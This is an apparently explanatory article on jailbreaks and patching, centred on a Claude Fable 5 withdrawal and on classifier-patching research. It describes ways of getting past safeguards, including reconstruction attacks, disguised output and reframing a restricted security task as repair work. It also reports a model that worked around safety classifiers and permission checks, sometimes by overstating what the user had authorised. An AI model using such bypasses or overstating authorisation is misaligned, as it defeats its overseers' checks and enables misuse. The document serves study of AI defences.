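# Can patching jailbreaks make an AI model safe enough for public release?

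## Jailbreaks and the safeguards they get past

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, the measures its developer has taken against misuse. The models here are large language models, which power products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They take in text (the prompt) and produce text, and increasingly they also write software and operate other programs. Developers want them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Users have found ways around these refusals since the first of these systems reached the public. Developers respond with patches, changes to the safeguards that stop a jailbreak once it is known.

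Microsoft defines a jailbreak as a technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail, according to Kumari's *Explained*, a newspaper guide from November 2026. By this definition, getting a model to do something counts as a jailbreak only if a safeguard was meant to prevent it. Anthropic, for example, does not try to stop users from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts ahead of every conversation, because it publishes those instructions anyway. A jailbreak also does not mean that anyone has broken into a computer. Kumari points out that the damage depends on what the model can do and which data and tools it can reach.

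*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines a successful jailbreak formally. It treats the model as a function M that turns a prompt into a response. Let P be a harmful prompt that M would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation T to P and submits T(P), and the model returns R = M(T(P)). The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(R, P), a yes-or-no verdict on whether the response fulfils the intent of the original prompt, is true. The judge compares R with P rather than with T(P) because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition.

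For example, suppose a publisher puts a chatbot on its website to discuss its detective novels, and forbids it to reveal who the murderer is. P is the plain question, T(P) is whatever a clever reader types instead, and the jailbreak succeeds if the answer gives the murderer away. If the chatbot stops refusing but names the wrong character, it has misbehaved, but the jailbreak has failed because the reader still hasn't learned who the murderer is.

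### The path of a request

Few developers of the most capable models rely on the model's own refusals alone. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public in June 2026, and lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring as its safeguards. They apply to a request in roughly the following order.

A request to a model starts from an account, and access rules determine which model the account holder can use and with which safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with identical weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves). Anyone can use Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. A prompt cannot change these access rules, so someone who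 wants to get around them has to commit ordinary fraud, using a false identity or another person's account.

Next, an input classifier checks the prompt. A safety classifier is a separate AI system, usually smaller than the main model, that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Making it block more readily also restricts more legitimate use. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the requests that the classifiers blocked, and it notified users of the switch. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no switch.

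A jailbreak gets past the input classifier by making the request look innocent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes one type, the reconstruction attack, which splits forbidden content into harmless-looking pieces that the main model puts back together.

If the classifier lets the prompt through, the main model reads it along with the system prompt. Safety training has taught the model to decline some requests, and the system prompt can reinforce that training. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its claude.ai website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. The trained refusal is the oldest target of jailbreaks. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, sorts the manual attacks on it into two groups. Some exploit competing objectives. The model has also learned to do what users ask, and an attacker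 can use this to overcome the refusal. The others exploit mismatched generalisation. A model's general training covers many more kinds of text than its safety training does, so an attacker can put a request in a form that the model understands but its safety training didn't cover.

An output classifier then checks the answer. Attackers try to get past it by having the model disguise what it writes, because an answer in code looks harmless to a classifier that sees nothing else. Anthropic found that its first system was vulnerable to this and replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single one that reads each answer together with the request that produced it. In tests with human attackers, the change cut successful jailbreaks by more than half. It also needed 50% more computing power, so Anthropic added a first check that needs less, a probe that reads the model's internal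 activity and sends only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier. According to Kumari, OpenAI is working on something similar, with classifiers that monitor a model's internal signals and can stop an answer partway through. The sequence of input check, model and output check therefore simplifies how the newest systems work, but it still describes the places where a jailbreak has to succeed.

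Disguising a request can also hurt the attacker by making the model less capable. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks lowered the model's score on a benchmark of expert-level science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. Other jailbreaks lowered the score much less, which Anthropic calls concerning because it suggests that attackers can find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

As a last safeguard, the developer searches its logs for patterns of misuse. By then a successful jailbreak has already produced an answer, but the search can still uncover an attack spread over many requests, lead the developer to close an account, and provide material for a patch. This requires keeping records, so in June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. Business customers objected. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos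 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that in September the company introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system meant to give these customers complete privacy, so the 30-day rule is no longer the whole policy.

Developers call this arrangement defence in depth. An attacker must get past all of several imperfect safeguards, which leads to disagreement about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it by prompting alone. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied this was a real jailbreak, citing the strength of its classifiers. A prompt that gets past the model's trained refusal but is stopped by a classifier has beaten only one safeguard. A headline does not always make clear whether an attack beat one safeguard or the whole system.

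### Counting and sorting jailbreaks

Before the publisher opens its chatbot to the public, it might pay ten readers to spend a week trying to make the chatbot reveal the murderer's name. This is red-teaming, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. A bug bounty is a variant in which the owner rewards outsiders for each weakness they report. If nine of the readers' 200 attempts succeed, the attack success rate is 4.5%. If a visitor asks who killed Julius Caesar and an oversensitive classifier blocks the question, that is a false positive, a legitimate request that the safeguards stop.

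Anthropic reports that its first generation of these classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, which means they stopped about 95% of the attacks that would have worked on the unguarded model. They also raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. The successor system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic.

An attack success rate doesn't distinguish a reliable jailbreak from a series of lucky ones. The publisher's nine successes might be nine different prompts that each worked once by luck, or one prompt that works every time and that one reader submitted nine times. The rate is 4.5% either way, but in the second case anybody who learns the prompt can get the murderer's name whenever they like. Xu and colleagues make the related objections that two attacks with similar rates can exploit quite different weaknesses, and that an attack with a high rate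 may fail to reproduce from one run to the next. They propose replacing the rate with seven measures.

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour or a few, such as a prompt that reveals the ending of one novel. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests, such as a prompt that reveals the ending of every novel in the catalogue and the authors' home addresses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a category of minor jailbreaks, which unlock only responses that the classifiers block as a precaution and that are very unlikely to do harm.

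"Universal" is a matter of degree, and a universal jailbreak does not necessarily work on every request. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a severity scale in November 2026 whose top grade for scope requires success in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A universal jailbreak also may not work on models other than the one it was found on. NIST calls an attack that does "transferable".

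### Two neighbouring problems

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, defines a jailbreak as input that the user provides to circumvent safety constraints. In prompt injection, as the term is used here, someone else hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the user is the victim. If a reader asks the publisher's chatbot to summarise a review that contains a hidden line telling chatbots to recommend a rival's books, the reader gets a corrupted answer despite having done nothing wrong.

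The terms for these attacks are not settled. NIST calls attacks that use hidden instructions indirect prompt injection. It uses direct prompt injection, a category that overlaps with jailbreaks, for attacks in which the user's own instructions override those of the application's designer. The defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks differ enough that Anthropic tests the two separately. A good result on prompt injection, such as Mythos 5.1's on an external benchmark for the indirect kind, is no evidence of how well a model resists jailbreaks.

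A model can also misbehave with no attacker present. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the aim in each case was to finish the user's task. The result can resemble a jailbreak because a safeguard has failed, but jailbreak patches aren't designed for these failures, which involve no adversarial prompt to collect and block.

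### Three claims about a model

After a developer has patched a jailbreak, it may say any of three things, and public discussion often runs them together:

- A known jailbreak is fixed.
- No jailbreak has been found.
- No jailbreak exists.

When Anthropic returned Fable 5 to the public at the end of June 2026, it reported in a post that a new classifier blocks one particular jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. The figure covers only that technique, and Anthropic did not claim that the classifier blocks it every time.

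On the second, it wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. That claim is limited to universal jailbreaks, and the same post accepts that people had found minor ones. The strength of such a claim also depends on who has looked, for how long and with what methods. At the launch three weeks earlier, Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, but added that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had made progress towards one in a brief period of testing.

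Jailbreak test results do separate stronger safeguards from weaker ones. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI reports running the same attacks on four leading models and finding hundreds of reliable jailbreaks on the two weakest and none on the two strongest. But that finding covers only the attacks FAR.AI tried. A claim that nobody has found a jailbreak can become false at any time, even if the model doesn't change. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, testers have found universal jailbreaks even in the most advanced models, including one that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

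The third claim is much stronger than the first two. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, the claim is that Judge(M(T(P)), P) is false for every harmful prompt P and every possible transformation T. If it is true, there are no jailbreaks to find or patch. But failing to find jailbreaks does not prove it. A publisher that has blocked all nine successful prompts, and whose ten readers have then failed for another week to find more, has good grounds for the first two claims but has not established the third. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model, including its own, fully robust to jailbreaks.

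Whether patching can make a model safe enough for public release therefore depends on whether the third claim is attainable for a model that anyone may prompt in any way they like, and on whether a release requires it or something weaker is enough. People who agree that it is unattainable can still disagree about what a release requires. Anthropic described Fable 5's safeguards as "robust enough for a general release" in the same announcement that called the complete prevention of universal jailbreaks likely impossible. Its stated goal was to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. MLCommons is more concerned about the remaining jailbreaks, and treats susceptibility to them as a sign that a system may be too unreliable to deploy. Someone who thinks a single universal jailbreak in the wrong hands would be a catastrophe could agree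 with Anthropic that complete prevention is likely impossible and conclude that the model should not be released.

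## Claude Fable 5: withdrawn over one jailbreak and returned after a patch

In June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew it from all users because of a single jailbreak. The US government had imposed export controls on the model. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), this was the government's first explicit limit on the release of a leading AI model. Anthropic patched the jailbreak, the government lifted the controls, and the model returned on 1 July.

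### The release

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like the later 5.1 versions, they were one model with two sets of safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to partners in Project Glasswing, which lets vetted organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and repair flaws in their own software. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had thought a model of this class too disruptive for any existing safeguards and had let only a handful of organisations use it.

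The main worry was hacking. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is code that uses it. The first Mythos model could find vulnerabilities that human experts had missed for decades and combine several into a complete attack without human help.

The case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended on its safeguards. Anthropic reported in the two models' system card that Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers flagged the tasks as hacking and passed them to Opus 4.8. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the staff working on these safeguards. It also says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, outside firms and its own teams spent thousands of hours attacking them. A source close to Anthropic told Axios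 that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

### What the Amazon researchers obtained

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a Glasswing partner, tested Fable 5 in its first days and found a jailbreak. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but adds that Amazon may have been acting on its own.

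Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the government. The detailed public accounts of its researchers' report come from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review the report. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

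According to Moussouris, the researchers gave Fable 5 some open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and some new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. In several manual steps, they then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs. This was a simple kind of jailbreak, in which the user presents a restricted task as a permitted one.

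On 12 June Anthropic wrote that the technique had identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. This may be the same material that Moussouris calls test scripts, since one way to test a repair is to try the exploit on it. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that the ability to write such code appeared to be what alarmed the White House. Such a demonstration, called a proof of concept, can show an attacker how to break into a system, but it also helps a security team understand what to protect.

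Anthropic then tested other models and reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could produce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak's capability gain (what it lets an attacker do beyond the tools already available) was close to zero.

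Anthropic made these comparisons itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result. Moussouris agreed that other leading models would find the same bugs, but she doesn't describe running a comparison herself. Stamos also thought the gain was small. He pointed out that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel and ask for every security bug, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise. He said only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack.

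### From a phone call to a worldwide suspension

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call Amazon had scheduled about another subject. They encouraged him to speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Amazon sources told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

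Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a remark to Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details. Since the sources on both sides are anonymous, it's hard to know how much chance Anthropic had to fix the jailbreak before the order came.

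The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get government approval before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to any foreign national. US export rules treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign staff. The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone.

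The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. By then, Anthropic had extended Mythos access to about 50 more organisations than the government had approved, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. If these reports are accurate, the order is weak evidence of how serious the government thought the jailbreak was.

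### The dispute over how serious it was

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued for the order in a post on X on 13 June. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Sacks co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and left his job as White House AI adviser earlier in the year. He said the post reflected what he believed after conversations with people inside and outside government, so his account of the talks is second-hand.

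Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found the jailbreak. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused because he did not consider it serious. "Anthropic prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety," Sacks wrote. He said the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. He also accused the company of inconsistency, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Anthropic had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and Sacks argued that a jailbreak that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor.

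This argument assumes that the Amazon technique unlocked the abilities that make Mythos dangerous, and neither Moussouris's account nor Anthropic's supports that. But officials had an argument that doesn't depend on this assumption. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, the Amazon report convinced them that jailbreaks giving access to dangerous abilities were about to appear. They also reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too. On this view, how quickly the safeguard failed matters more than the fact that the output was harmless. This also explains why officials were unmoved when Anthropic pointed to other models that could do the same. One told Axios that those models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

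Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed nothing specific to Mythos. It later classed the technique as a minor jailbreak, one that obtains only what the classifiers block as a precaution. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the suspension, Anthropic also objected to the standard the order implied. It wrote that perfect resistance was probably out of reach for every developer. Every safeguard in the industry was open to narrow jailbreaks, it argued, so recalling models over them would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

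Anthropic's objection is strong if the government demanded perfect safeguards, but much weaker if it demanded a patch. Sacks described a demand to fix one known jailbreak, which a company can meet without claiming anything about jailbreaks it hasn't seen. Herrera and Nolan, citing press accounts, report that officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. That amounts to asking for proof that no jailbreak exists, which many AI security experts say no known technique can provide.

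The publisher's chatbot that must not reveal the murderer can illustrate the disagreement over how serious the jailbreak was. Suppose a visitor tricks it into revealing a plot detail that the publisher had blocked as a precaution, even though the detail is printed on the back cover. The publisher would be right that the trick did no damage. A critic could reply that the chatbot also has access to the murderer's name, and that a safeguard that failed once may fail again. The obvious next step would be to try the same trick, and variations of it, to get the name. Anthropic says that the Amazon technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it has not described any attempt to extend the technique.

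Outside security specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. Moussouris went further than the company and denied that the researchers had bypassed any safeguard. She wrote that defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day, and that a model that couldn't help with this would be worse at defence. She predicted that nobody could "meaningfully" fix the behaviour and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defenders.

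Stamos organised an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. Over 40 people had signed it by the evening of Sunday 14 June, and soon more than 100 had, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signatories argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders while attackers could keep using other models, including Chinese ones.

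The letter shows how much expert opinion was against the order, but it adds little evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris appears to have been the only signatory who had read Amazon's report, and she acknowledged that her colleagues had not. The signatories' statement that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws also fits poorly with Anthropic's own tests, in which the unrestricted model did far better than Opus 4.8. The letter is more convincing about Fable 5 with its safeguards working, which is the product the public had.

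Other critics objected to how the government acted rather than to its view of the jailbreak. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepts that export limits on AI models may sometimes be justified. But he said in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* that decisions to impose them need a transparent process with consistent standards. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order relied on powers that Congress had not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

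### The patch and the return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. The company then worked with the government and Amazon to review the report. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

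The patch was a new safety classifier that Anthropic trained to recognise and block the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says in its post that the classifier blocks the reported technique in "over 99%" of cases, while CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%. The difference matters to an attacker who can keep trying, because one attempt in 100 gets through at 99% and one in 1,000 at 99.9%. Anthropic adds that in the rare cases where the model may still answer, the information isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

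Anthropic is the only source for both the 99% figure and the description of the remaining answers. Its post omits the number of attempts in the test and how much they differed from Amazon's prompts, so readers can't tell whether the classifier would stop someone who knew about the patch and rephrased the request to avoid it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the export controls, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also reports. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is a general judgement, and Anthropic does not claim that CAISI confirmed the 99% figure. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly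 even of the safeguards that were in place when the government ordered the restrictions.

Anthropic acknowledged that the patch's new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that she had warned of this, because routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work. Her prediction was partly right. Defenders lost some legitimate use of the model, but Anthropic did block the technique, at least by its own measurements.

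It is also unclear how much protection the patch added. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. An attacker who wanted only what the Amazon researchers obtained might still get it from that model. The patch would be more valuable if variations of the technique could have exposed abilities that only Fable 5 has, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether they could.

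### The jailbreaks that the patch did not address

Anthropic produced a patch within 18 days of the order, which partly supports Sacks's complaint that the company could have fixed the jailbreak when the government asked. The patch does not show that Anthropic could have fixed it in the hours before the order, or that the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks claimed.

The government agreed to Fable 5's return without establishing a rule for the next case. OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 broadly, even though findings from the UK's AI Security Institute suggested that its jailbreaks might be more severe than Fable 5's, according to the news site Forkast. A developer could not easily tell from these two cases which jailbreak would lead the government to act.

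There was also good reason to expect more jailbreaks of Fable 5. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that an earlier version of Anthropic's defences withstood 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, but narrower ones still turned up. Anthropic expected people to find many minor jailbreaks of Fable 5 and some narrow harmful ones. When the model returned, the company opened a programme for researchers to report them.

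Other jailbreaks may have worked on Fable 5 from the start. When the model came out, the security firm 0DIN tried its collection of known jailbreaks on it. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 of them worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. These are the firm's own counts, and they show a large improvement from one model to the next. But the suspension cut the testing short, so Hall treats 11 as a minimum. Anthropic built its new classifier to stop the technique that Amazon had reported, and its 99% figure doesn't measure whether any of those 11 still work.

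## What a patch fixes and what it leaves open

Anthropic patched Fable 5 with a new classifier. A developer can also retrain the main model to refuse the requests a jailbreak got it to answer, but that takes longer. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) notes that retraining a leading model is so slow and expensive that its safety training often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate classifier is smaller, and the developer can replace it without changing the model, so research on fast patches has concentrated on classifiers.

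### From a report to a new classifier

Patching begins when the developer learns of a jailbreak, which may happen through a bug bounty, its own monitoring or government testers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a team that looks for weaknesses in leading models and works with the developers to repair them, according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of new jailbreaks. Someone then has to sort the reports, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* relays a warning from AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre that this can take considerable work.

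Next, the developer tries to reproduce the jailbreak, because a screenshot of a forbidden answer shows only that a prompt worked once. Xu and colleagues tested how consistent attack methods are by having each one produce ten prompts for each of 12 forbidden questions. One method's ten prompts for a question nearly always had the same outcome, while outcomes for the method with the highest average success rate in their survey varied almost as much as coin tosses.

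The developer also needs to know how many kinds of harmful request the jailbreak works on. Piet and colleagues built a system that checks this automatically. It separates the trick in a prompt from the forbidden request and replaces the request with ten others, each from a different category of harm. If the model gives harmful answers in at least five categories, the system treats the trick as a universal jailbreak. Narrow jailbreaks usually fail this test because the model keeps answering the original request even after the system replaces it. The publisher of the detective novels could run a similar test by using the trick that revealed one murderer to ask about ten other books.

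A classifier trained on only one example of a jailbreak may learn to recognise that prompt and little else, so the developer needs variants. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) used a method they call jailbreak proliferation, in which another language model summarises the strategy behind a jailbreak and then writes similar prompts asking for other forbidden things. Some of the generated prompts were useless because they no longer made the forbidden request.

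The developer then trains the classifier to label the variants as dangerous and ordinary requests as harmless. Peng and colleagues used about 5,000 to 6,000 of each.

Before release, the developer reruns old jailbreaks and a large sample of legitimate requests. Both checks are necessary because retraining can make a classifier worse. To save computing power, Piet and colleagues retrained their classifier each week on only the half of the available data it was least certain about. It caught 97.8% of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than a version they never retrained.

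If the results are good enough, the developer puts the new classifier in front of the model. Some jailbreaks require larger changes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company has given AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, access to its systems at several stages of development. CyberScoop reports that this testing found a universal jailbreak so severe that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of trying to patch it.

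### How retraining differs from repairing software

The word "patch" comes from software, where a fault usually has a location. Suppose a website lets people log in with an empty password because a programmer forgot to check for one. Another programmer can find where the check belongs in the code and add it, after which empty passwords fail for everybody. The programmer may misunderstand the fault or introduce a new one, but can read the code and work out which inputs the change affects.

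A classifier has no such line of code. It gives every prompt a score and blocks the prompt if the score reaches a threshold. The score depends on a very large number of parameters, which training adjusts together so that the classifier's verdicts fit the examples better. This can change the score of any prompt, including prompts that have nothing to do with the jailbreak. After training, the developer can check that the classifier blocks the reported jailbreak and each variant the developer has generated. But the developer can find out a prompt's score only by running the classifier on it, so it can't check prompts that nobody has generated.

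A developer could instead write a rule that blocks prompts containing certain text patterns, which is closer to an ordinary software patch. Peng and colleagues found that such rules were among the best defences against new prompts of the kind they were written for, but lost much more of their effect than a retrained classifier when the attack changed. The publisher would have the same trouble with a rule against the word "murderer", since a reader could avoid the word by asking who did it.

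Piet and colleagues make a better comparison, between jailbreak detectors and antivirus software, which stops known attacks and, with luck, some new ones. Antivirus software needs constant updates and doesn't fix the weaknesses of the computer it protects. A new classifier likewise leaves the main model unchanged, so the model would presumably still answer a forbidden request that the classifier let through.

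### The Rapid Response experiment

Peng and colleagues, at least two of whom worked at Anthropic, observed that attackers had broken several promising defences within hours of release. So they measured how well a developer can recover after seeing a few successful attacks, rather than looking for a defence that no attack could beat.

The researchers used six attack techniques, including gradual conversations, coded text and requests embedded in harmless-looking tasks. For each technique, they also prepared a variant that the defender would never see, such as a different code. They attacked GPT-4o and two small open-weight language models, each with Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2 checking the prompts. The forbidden requests in the tests differed from those in the training examples, so a classifier could not do well by memorising requests.

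Suppose a reader gets the murderer's name by asking for it as a crossword clue. The publisher retrains its classifier on that prompt and hundreds of similar clues. It then tests the classifier on new crossword clues, a kind of attack the classifier has seen, and on anagrams, an unseen variant.

After retraining on one example of each technique, the classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on attacks similar to those examples and by 93.6% on unseen variants. For every 1,000 attacks of each kind that would have succeeded before the patch, about four similar attacks and 64 unseen variants would still succeed.

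Much of this depended on proliferation, the generation of variants of each attack technique. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, about 12% of all attacks still succeeded. When they added variants from 1,000 generation attempts per technique, the figure fell to about 1.3%. Using a stronger language model to write the variants also helped, though less consistently.

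The patch hardly increased refusals of ordinary requests, which the researchers took from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They caution that this result may make the patch look better than it is. Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on WildChat, so retraining on those requests would have made it better at recognising them as harmless, regardless of what it learned about jailbreaks.

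The experiment is good evidence that a patch can work on prompts other than the one it was made for. It is weaker evidence that a patch will stop attackers who are trying to get around it. The researchers chose the variants in advance, whereas an attacker who can test the patched system will look for one it misses. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the patching works may be able to exploit its peculiarities. They also assumed that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after the model gives it, but a developer can't do this if it never notices the attack.

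### Keeping a classifier up to date

One round of patching is not enough if jailbreaks keep changing. Piet and colleagues studied this with 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a classifier on the first month of data and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

They then retrained the classifier every week. Checking thousands of prompts by hand would be expensive, so they had the classifier label each week's prompts itself and trained the next version on those labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed over the whole period fell from about 4% to 0.3%. This was as good as retraining with correct labels for every prompt.

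The method worked because the jailbreaks of 2023 changed slowly enough that the classifier could usually label each week's new prompts correctly. When it started with only a week of human labels instead of a month, its mistakes accumulated, and at a false positive rate of 1% it did slightly worse than a classifier without updates. It would also miss an entirely new technique, then train on its own label marking that technique as harmless. The automated check for universal jailbreaks caught some of these new techniques because it examines the model's answers, not the prompt's wording.

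The data probably make patching look easier than it is. Many of the prompts came from a website where users voted for jailbreaks that worked, and developers are most likely to find the popular ones. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier and did not design prompts to get past it, so an adaptive attack would be a harder test.

More recent work tries to anticipate new attacks. *DARWIN* (2026) continuously trains a classifier on new jailbreaks that an automated attacker develops. The classifier caught an average of 95% of unsafe prompts across nine benchmarks, which means it missed about one in 20. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that records its failures in databases and consults them when it checks later prompts and answers. It scored 95.8% on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. The developers of each defence ran the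 tests themselves, and the results may not hold up elsewhere.

### Why a fix stops some attacks and misses others

Peng and colleagues draw on Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's 2023 explanation of jailbreaks, which attributes them to competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. NIST uses the same two weaknesses to sort manual attacks. Both help explain why it is hard to predict what range of attacks a patch will block.

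Jailbreaks that rely on competing objectives exploit the model's training to follow instructions. A patch can teach the model to refuse one form of this attack, but it cannot remove that training, because a model that didn't follow instructions would be useless. Peng and colleagues made one of their unseen variants by taking an attack of this kind and adding another instruction that exploited the same training.

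Mismatched generalisation limits a patch because the new examples cover one jailbreak format and leave the model's handling of others unchanged. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that a version of Llama Guard, a classifier, blocked 72% of unsafe requests in plain language, but 50%, 20% and 12% when the requests came in three jailbreak formats that it hadn't trained on.

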